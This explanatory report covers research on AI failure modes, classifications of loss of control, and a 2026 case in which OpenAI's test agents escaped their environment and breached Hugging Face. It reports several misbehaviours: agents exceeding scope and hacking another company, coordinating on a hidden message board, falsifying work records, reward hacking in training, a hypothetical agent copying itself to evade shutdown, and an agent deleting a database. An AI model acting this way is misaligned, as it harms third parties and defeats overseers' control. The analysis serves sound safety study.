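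| Four answers (the truth is 0) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

The first two models are equally wrong, but one errs consistently in one direction, while the other's answers scatter around the truth. The last model is almost perfect but has an incoherence of 100%, because incoherence describes the makeup of the error, not its size.

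Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether bias or variance would make up more of AI's errors as AI improves. They treat bias as a sign of a system that consistently pursues a wrong objective, and variance as a sign of what they call a "hot mess", a system whose actions serve no goal. In summer 2025 they ran language models at least 30 times on each question or task. Those models are now well behind the best available.

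| Task | Models | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge) | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on GPQA; the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on both | How far the model's choices, or the probabilities it gives to the options, are from the correct answer |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems) | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini | Which automatic tests the model's code passes |
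| Questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept disconnection | Mainly the same three models | Distance from the answer labelled safe, or, without answer options, how much the written replies vary |
| A toy problem: moving step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface | Small models the team trained, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters | Distance from the lowest point |

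For multiple-choice questions, the team's main measure replaces squared distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Other versions gave similar results.

On any single pass-or-fail software test, the coding measure of incoherence equals the model's success rate. Suppose a model passes a test in 27 of 30 runs. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, its average is 0.9, its error is 0.1, its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09. Variance makes up 90% of the error, so the model's incoherence is 90%. A model that always fails has an incoherence of 0%. High incoherence on such a test therefore means that the model usually passes.

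### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held on every kind of task, and they consider it their most robust result. On the coding problems, higher success rates alone can't explain it, because total error also rose with the number of actions.

Harder questions make models reason for longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the team compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

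One of the safety questions, about being disconnected, is relevant to the shutdown experiments. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to it on almost every attempt. The team chose this example because it was one of the most variable, so it is not typical. Still, anyone who had asked only once could have concluded that the model had a settled wish to stay on or willingness to be turned off.

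The results for larger models are mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Their errors also became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In the toy problem, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, learning where the lowest point was before they could reliably get there.

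The team also reports an earlier survey by one of its members, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they pursue a single set of goals. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked lower for consistency.

Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that when advanced AI fails at complex work, its failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still consider such failures dangerous. Their prediction also excludes bad goals that people train into a system by mistake. As models improve, variance should shrink, and so should any gap between a model's behaviour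 and its training objective, but a flaw in the objective itself would remain and make up a growing share of the error. They therefore recommend more work on goal misspecification and on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well.

Hägele and colleagues' exception covers the agent that rewrites its tests but not the CoinRun agent, whose objective had no flaw. In the paper's terms, the CoinRun agent's error would be nearly all bias, because it does the same thing whenever it meets the same level. Its results varied only because the coin moved, although a 59% success rate looks erratic. Hägele and colleagues did not test a change like this, since their benchmarks mostly consist of the kind of work that training had prepared the models to do. The two experiments therefore do not contradict each other. Systems may make scattered errors on familiar kinds of work and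 still go wrong consistently when the world changes in a way that training did not cover.

### Does variance say anything about goals?

Much of the early criticism of the paper appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objects first to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent cannot pursue anything effectively. But by the paper's definition, a model that almost never errs is highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

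One of the paper's contributors conceded much of this in a reply. The contributor wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" was a more precise name for what the team had measured, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The team has since revised the blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

RobertM's objection about ability is more important. The small models in the toy problem made consistent errors because they could not do the task, not because they were pursuing a different goal. A student who misremembers a formula will get the same wrong answer every time without intending to, so bias is not proof of a wrong goal.

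Variance does not rule out a goal, either. A burglar who tries a different window every night still has the same goal of breaking in. Similarly, a model that has learned to guess when it doesn't know may invent a different book title each time someone asks for a source. Its answers would show high variance, although its tendency to guess never changes. To learn about a system's goals, researchers would have to measure the outcomes that matter to those goals, and nobody knows in advance which outcomes those are. Hägele and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that their method requires a well-defined correct answer and provides little information about hidden or open-ended goals.

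RobertM also complains that the paper almost assumes that systems won't deceive people about their aims. Another contributor replies that such deception would be measured as bias, because the system would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want. That is true only where the system's behaviour reveals its aims. A deceptive model that recognised a benchmark as a test could answer every question correctly, leaving no error to divide into bias and variance.

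*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers, but suggests that the questions may be the cause. A short chain of plausible reasoning might support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain could support any of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more whichever model made them. The comparison within each question does not rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

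RobertM pointed out that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The second contributor answered that two of the three main comparisons, the toy problem and the survey, show a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. Those are the two weakest comparisons, because the survey records the opinions of 11 people and the toy models are thousands of times smaller than the larger Qwen3 models. The third comparison, the only one that uses real language models, gave mixed results. The contributor also argued that trends in the errors of small models have often predicted those of much larger ones, and are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. This is a fair reason to run such experiments, but a trend has to be clear before anyone can extend it.

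The paper is good evidence that 2025 language models often failed in different ways on different attempts at long tasks, but weak evidence about what goals a more capable system would have.

### Are erratic systems safer?

The second contributor thinks erratic advanced AI would be much better than AI that skillfully pursues a wrong goal, because any unwanted goal would differ between copies of a system and from one moment to the next. This would certainly make some disasters less likely. For example, a secret plan that needs thousands of copies to cooperate for a year will probably fail if each copy's goal keeps changing. But an erratic system can still do great damage with a single action, such as opening the wrong valve in a chemical plant.

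Erratic errors are also easier to correct. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each science question many times and averaged the answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers removed about 97% of the variance, but bias stayed the same. Similarly, if a hundred copies of the CoinRun agent voted on where to go, they would vote to go right. Averaging does not work for irreversible actions, but companies have a commercial reason to use it where it does work, and the errors that remain would then be the consistent ones.

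Greater capability may also make up for poor coherence. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an AI with a capability of 100 that applies a fifth of it coherently has an effective capability of 20, while a human organisation with a capability of 10 that applies nine tenths of it coherently has 9.

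Commenters on RobertM's post make the same argument with animals. A nematode worm may pursue its few aims more consistently than a person does, but one commenter notes that a young civilisation of orcas would much rather have worms than humans as neighbours. So even if the industrial-accident view is right about how AI will fail, it does not show that people would stay in control of a highly capable system.

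### Modest skill against weak defences

At the hospital, a ward sister would have stopped a less skilled agent. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post on artificial superintelligence (ASI), challenges the assumption that someone like her will be there and that people will listen to her. It argues that most stories of AI takeover feature a brilliant machine because their writers want to convince readers who expect people to respond sensibly. The post considers what would happen if people responded badly.

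It imagines AI systems that are slightly better than people at some scientific work but unremarkable as strategists. Their goals are recognisably bad, and they work slowly with human sympathisers, partly in public, to engineer a virus. The people who raise the alarm have no authority, and those with authority are busy, unconvinced or involved. Governments order companies to switch off safety measures that slow them down, and companies skip others because they would raise costs by 2%. The systems don't need brilliant strategy because the people who could stop them keep making basic mistakes.

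These systems pursue a wrong goal consistently but with only moderate skill, so they are not a hot mess. The post therefore describes a danger that neither experiment measures, one that depends on how capable AI is compared with the people trying to stop it. A system could become more dangerous without improving if the organisations around it became more careless.

The post lists real mistakes as evidence of carelessness. In one, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a model's reward during training. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible, whatever the request. The team was asleep and noticed only when the training run had finished. The fault was in the training code, and the model learned the resulting wrong goal very well.

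A list of blunders doesn't show that people would fail to respond to an obvious threat to their lives, and the post gives no probability for its scenario. One commenter doubts that moderately capable systems would kill everyone, because a disaster could disrupt the chip factories, research labs and internet that AI development depends on, stopping further progress while many people were still alive. Another hopes for a near miss with severe damage, which might frighten organisations into taking more care. The same commenter suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk is about competence. Some pessimists agree with optimists that existing safety methods could work, but do not expect the people building AI to use them properly.

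## How academic papers and official reports classify loss of control

An agent could escape its operators' control because it has a wrong goal or because it makes erratic mistakes. People can also lose control of an agent that does exactly what they ask, as happened at the hospital. Whether loss of control counts as a malfunction therefore depends on the classification. This matters because people look for a fault in a machine they believe has malfunctioned, but may not examine one that seems to work.

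### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and human autonomy. They put loss of control under malfunctions, along with unreliable answers. This grouping has some logic, because they define reliability as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intends, and a system that fights its operators is not working as intended.

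They analyse the two problems very differently, though. Their discussion of reliability covers how systems fail and how developers can make failures rarer, while their discussion of loss of control covers capability, propensity and deployment. The capabilities they list include deception, persuasion, recognising a test, evading oversight and self-replication. These are skills, so a search for faults would not find them.

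The deployment condition describes the setting in which an AI is used, not the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues divide it into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI has access to, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could set up new servers for itself, while a customer-service chatbot with the same skills but without that access could not.

Loss of control fits badly under "malfunctions" when someone has instructed the AI to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice, because they think AI should be free of human control, or because they have become attached to a particular system. The AI would then be doing what its user asked. This is still a malfunction if we judge the AI by what its developer or society wanted, but not if we judge it by its instructions.

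All of this concerns *active* loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. In *passive* loss of control, as in the hospital example, people may stop checking an AI's decisions because the decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because they trust the system, or because competitors who don't check get ahead. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios under systemic risks. So in their classification, losing control of AI is a malfunction if the AI took control from people, and a systemic effect if people gave it up.

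Other experts put both kinds under one definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) counts both passively ceding control and having AI undermine it. More than 100 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed to this research agenda, which was published in July 2026. It adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and that AI might slowly gain economic, cultural and political influence (gradual disempowerment). Some agents can already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and the agenda mentions credible fears that AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". The comparison does not suggest a malfunction, since invasive species, such as the rabbits that overran Australia, are healthy organisms.

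Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and helped steer the Singapore agenda, so their different classifications of loss of control do not reflect a dispute between rival groups of experts. The same experts can reasonably classify it differently for different purposes.

### Is a malfunction necessary?

In a "playbook" for policymakers from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. They use "malfunction" to mean either misalignment or a pure malfunction. In one example of a pure malfunction, an early language model explained the word "distribute" when users asked it about a very rare string of letters.

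Their argument has five steps:

1. AI capabilities, including those that could undermine control, will probably keep improving.
2. Economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use AI in more critical places, with more access and more permissions. A very capable system might also obtain these for itself.
3. Society will then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause loss of control.
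4. In that state, a malfunction is enough to set off the loss of control. Stix and colleagues compare the situation to a bomb that needs only a spark.
5. Even if researchers solve misalignment, nobody can guarantee that a system will never suffer a pure malfunction. Unless safeguards hold indefinitely, loss of control will probably follow.

Although the main claim is about malfunction, the argument also depends heavily on capability. A malfunction would trigger the harm, but the system's capability is part of what would make that harm severe. A weak system could malfunction every day without causing anything worse than inconvenience.

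The last step is weaker than it looks because, although some malfunction is almost certain over a system's lifetime, most malfunctions would not cause loss of control. For example, an AI running a power grid could give a wrong definition of a word without affecting the power supply. Stix and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the state of vulnerability as one in which a catalyst is sufficient to cause loss of control, but this makes it harder to show that society will ever reach that state.

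A risk that people face every year also need not become a near-certainty if the yearly chance falls fast enough. Suppose the chance of a serious enough malfunction is 1% a year. The chance of at least one is then about 40% over 50 years and 87% over 200 years. But if engineers halve the yearly chance every year, the total never reaches 2%. Stix and colleagues would answer that each new permission or use changes the risk, so every deployment brings a new chance of disaster. That is a good reason to doubt that the danger would shrink so steadily, but it does not show that disaster is likely, and they give no probabilities of their own.

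Stix and colleagues base their claim that a malfunction is *necessary* for loss of control on two official texts, but neither establishes it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, states that loss of control "may emerge from misalignment", which allows for other causes. The International AI Safety Report lists loss of control under malfunctions, but how a report groups risks is not evidence of what causes them. The claim is therefore closer to a definition than to an empirical finding.

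The hospital's successful agent has neither kind of malfunction, so under this account nothing has caused a loss of control, even though the board is no longer in charge in practice.

A driver sliding on ice has lost control before the car hits anything, even if the car has nothing wrong with it. Similarly, if the hospital cannot control its agent, it has already lost control, even if the agent has made no mistakes. A defender of the playbook could say that the hospital is merely vulnerable, and that loss of control would come later, when the agent misread a price list and nobody noticed. That danger is real and a good reason for the hospital to keep its planners, but it would be a result of losing control.

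Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because its uncertain nature does not suit their method, and they list how to measure it as an open question. Their claim is therefore best read as applying to the sudden or damaging events they studied. It does not show that passive loss of control requires a malfunction.

### Three degrees of severity

To find out what people mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They then distinguished three degrees:

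- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues do not count these cases as loss of control proper.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take it offline.
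- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

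score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in an event's cost adds about 7 points. The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

The chart's two axes are severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard the event is to interrupt. But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so each scenario's two scores are identical. The chart therefore cannot distinguish a brief catastrophe from a lesser harm that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure, and suggest studying cases where severity and persistence differ.

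Passive loss of control is one such case, and cost is a particularly bad measure of it. The hospital's agent saves money, so the hospital could lose all practical control over its own affairs and still score zero. The three degrees are more useful for sorting incidents that have already done damage, because they keep people from treating a deleted database as the start of a catastrophe.

### Classifications that give capability its own place

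The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out much of the danger. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables required countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the system could have contributed to the war without malfunctioning.

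AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side knowing that the other could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden submarines and missiles, a country might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to strike first. AI would have raised the risk of war just by processing data well, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the war itself need not involve any AI.

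They call such risks "structural". A change in one criminal's or engineer's behaviour could greatly reduce a risk from misuse or an accident, but it would make little difference to a structural risk, because someone else would face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

Structural pressures can also contribute to an apparent malfunction. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers had turned off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash.

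In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to the word "accident" for a similar reason. He thinks it makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and suggests that developers only need to be more careful, when they have incentives to be less careful. One commenter disagreed, writing that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can suggest that nobody in particular did wrong. Another wanted to keep a way to distinguish unintended disasters from intended ones, since newcomers often assume that warnings about AI refer only to villains. Both replies are fair, but neither resolves Krueger's worry that talk of accidents draws attention away from competition.

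Three years earlier, Critch and Krueger (2020) had separated capability from alignment more cleanly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI "prepotent" if, roughly, deploying it would transform the world in ways that people could not stop, whether or not it is misaligned. They argue that AI could threaten human survival without reaching human-level intelligence, so a prepotent system might be quite narrow.

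This separation shows two mistakes that developers could make. They might know that a system would be unstoppable but wrongly believe that it was aligned. Or they might fail to notice that it would be unstoppable, and release it with no more care than an ordinary product. Better tests of alignment would help with the first mistake, but in the second case developers might never run them, because nobody would think the system important enough to need them.

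The concept can also describe loss of control without a malfunction. People would be unable to stop even a perfectly aligned prepotent AI, although it was doing what they wanted. Some might be content with that, but they could do nothing if they later changed their minds and the AI did not change with them.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to society by asking who is accountable. Their method resembles fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers use a series of questions to cover every way a system could fail. The first answer of "no" determines the category:

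| Question | Category if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | "Bigger than expected" |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | "Worse than expected" |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

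If every answer is yes, the category is state weaponisation. The "bigger than expected" category includes a leak from a laboratory, an unexpectedly addictive product and a research prototype that somebody puts to a new use. In such cases, the failure is often in the creators' forecast. For example, a product can become addictive because it entertains people so well.

Diffusion of responsibility covers harm that no single creator could have prevented. Critch and Russell imagine fully automated companies that trade mainly with one another and become so necessary that people cannot shut them down. At first, each company's management software does what its managers want. The companies' objectives later turn out to conflict with human survival, so this is misalignment in a broad sense. But the harm comes from how the companies interact, and an engineer examining one company's software might find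 no fault.

Because the questions have yes-or-no answers, every harm fits into a category. Critch and Russell admit that this alone does not make a classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Their classification is useful for assigning responsibility, but much less useful for identifying rogue AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that it does not consider whether, or how many, humans help cause the catastrophe. An AI acting alone and a group of people using AI could therefore fall into the same category.

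In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues classified the sources of AI catastrophe into four groups: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI. These can easily overlap. For example, a race might lead a company to skip its safety tests, and the system it released might then go rogue.

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists these four categories among many others, but Chin prefers to describe each risk along several dimensions. One dimension is whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want, which is very close to the distinction between capability and malfunction. Chin classifies sudden loss of control, in which a superintelligent AI takes over, as a risk from competence. Gradual loss of control is labeled "variable" in the main discussion but "competent" in the summary. "Variable"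 seems the better label, because a society that depends on AI could suffer from either the AI's skill or its mistakes.

Sudden and gradual loss of control also require different remedies. To prevent a sudden takeover, Chin suggests halting development when AI approaches dangerous levels of automated research. Developers can do much less about gradual loss, because people want the capabilities that cause it. Governments and employers would have to manage how AI enters the economy and make sure people can still meet their needs.

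### Definitions in law and policy

Regulators need a more precise definition of loss of control than researchers do, because they have to decide whether a particular event counts, such as an OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face in 2026. Stix and colleagues compared several official definitions and found that they differ on what has to go wrong for an event to count.

The EU's code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is about what people can do, and it doesn't require the model to be faulty. It might even cover the hospital, depending on whether people who cannot do without a model still have the "ability" to shut it down.

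The definition, read literally, also covers the agent that deleted a database. Stix and colleagues argue that the EU cannot have meant it so broadly, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk. To count as systemic, a risk must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, contains a much longer definition. It includes AI that disobeys instructions, breaks rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, exceeds its intended scope, pursues different goals, undermines oversight or behaves unpredictably in ways that harm humanity. Almost everything on the list is a departure from what designers or operators wanted, so the definition largely omits passive loss of control. It also seems to cover minor failures, such as a chatbot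 answering in English after its user asks for French.

The 2024 action plan from Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI risk, centers its definition of loss of control on a future AI "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The same sentence also calls this a "failure mode". In RAND's definition, the failure is instead in human oversight, which does not adequately constrain an autonomous AI.

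The definitions also differ on whether people can regain control. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described loss of control as leaving "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that it was unclear whether this included cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, resolved the ambiguity by including cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

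### One agent in every classification

Suppose a company assigns an AI agent a week of data analysis. On the fifth day, the agent reads that its server will shut down that night. It rents another server with an account meant for buying software, copies itself there and finishes the work. Nobody had told it to do this or forbidden it. The copy keeps running, and the company discovers it a month later.

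Parts of this scenario have already happened in tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In February 2026, they judged that models could not yet reliably complete other steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

Some of the remedies below come from the authors, while others are what the label would naturally lead people to try.

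| Classification | Label for the agent | What the label implies for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | A malfunction; loss of control only if getting rid of the copy is extremely costly or impossible | Test whether agents can copy themselves and tend to do so, and limit their access |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, probably through misalignment, if the company can easily delete the copy | Remove any permission the task does not require |
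| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | An accident, with a structural cause if competition led the company to skip safeguards | Make the agent more robust, and change the incentives |
| Critch and Krueger | Not prepotent, unless people could not stop its effects | Before release, check separately whether people could stop it and whether it is aligned |
| Critch and Russell | If copies harm society, "bigger than expected" for a minor tool, or "worse than expected" for a major product | Forecast how far a product could spread and what harm it could do |
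| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI | Study how to keep agents' goals and behaviour under control |
| Chin | A risk from competence | Evaluate capabilities before release |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control if read literally, but probably too small to be a systemic risk | Require developers to assess and reduce the risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Loss of control, because the agent exceeded its intended scope | Have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are |
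| Gladstone action plan | Not loss of control while people can contain the copy | Keep AI from becoming too capable to contain |

A small change to the story would alter several of these labels. If the company had told the agent to use any computing power it needed, the copying would have been within its instructions and the agent would be much harder to call misaligned, but the unwatched copy would be no less dangerous.

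Limiting permissions works in both versions, so there is good reason to do it before people agree on the label. An agent that cannot rent a server cannot copy itself to one, whether it has a wrong goal, has misunderstood its task or is obeying a thief. Stix and colleagues expect companies to loosen such limits as agents become more useful. The hospital had loosened its limits deliberately, and for years it had no reason to regret doing so.

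## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software as part of a hacking test, but only into practice targets inside a closed environment. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

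The agents may have malfunctioned, pursued a badly specified goal too hard, or become capable enough to do something that weaker systems could not. We would expect different evidence in each case, and the published accounts are detailed enough for us to look for it.

### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to use a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

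Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server that OpenAI provided for installing software. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

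| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity at about this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but they decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents' traffic crashes the server, OpenAI discovers that someone has gained administrator access, and rebuilds it |
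| 8 July | A day after testing resumes, agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI system of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |

The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used access credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. Within 13 hours of first running code on a single worker, they had administrator-level access to parts of several computer clusters.

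Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted monitoring system with catching the intrusion. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

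OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Two of them matched credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack.

OpenAI then stopped the test and locked away the internal model. It also suspended some training, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

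Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also left a test environment and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

### What the agents were trying to do

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions and were "hyperfocused" on this narrow goal. METR's investigators found a different explanation. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use gave no access to the flag. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag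 and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI was not running that check.

The agents therefore spent days trying to get past an obstacle that did not exist. They tried to falsify the records of their own work, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check them closely. The classifying model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of it had taken part in the attack.

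### Did the agents malfunction?

The agents' behaviour does not fit a malfunction well. If they had malfunctioned, we would expect them to have misunderstood the limits of their task, or to have crossed those limits on some attempts and not others for no particular reason. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts on this point and found that agents often wrote that their behaviour was unintended. METR found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

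Of the 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Agents that were a "hot mess", in Hägele and colleagues' sense, would have acted less consistently. But these agents were reading one another's messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a settled goal than it would be if they had acted independently.

The agents did make one important mistake, which was to believe that OpenAI was running the scorer's check. Without that belief, most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. In this respect the breach resembles the case of the hospital agent that misread a price list. A better-informed agent would still have cheated, but it would have handed in its flag and left the company alone. If OpenAI had been running the check, the agents would have been right and would have had the same reason to attack.

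There were also ordinary failures of engineering and organisation. OpenAI unintentionally gave the agents impossible tasks, the server had security flaws that its maker did not know about, and staff saw several warnings without recognising how serious they were. These failures help explain why nobody stopped the agents in time, but they do not explain why the agents attacked another company.

### Was the goal the problem?

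If the problem lay in the agents' goals, the agents should misbehave most when they cannot succeed honestly, their training should have rewarded similar conduct, and changing their instructions should change their behavior without changing their skills. OpenAI reports evidence of all three.

ExploitGym includes 198 tasks, 22% of the total, that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the message board.

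OpenAI then reviewed the training of the models involved. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. This kind of cheating, which became more common as training went on, is an example of goal misspecification. The message board looks more like goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit over to situations where the tool was not available.

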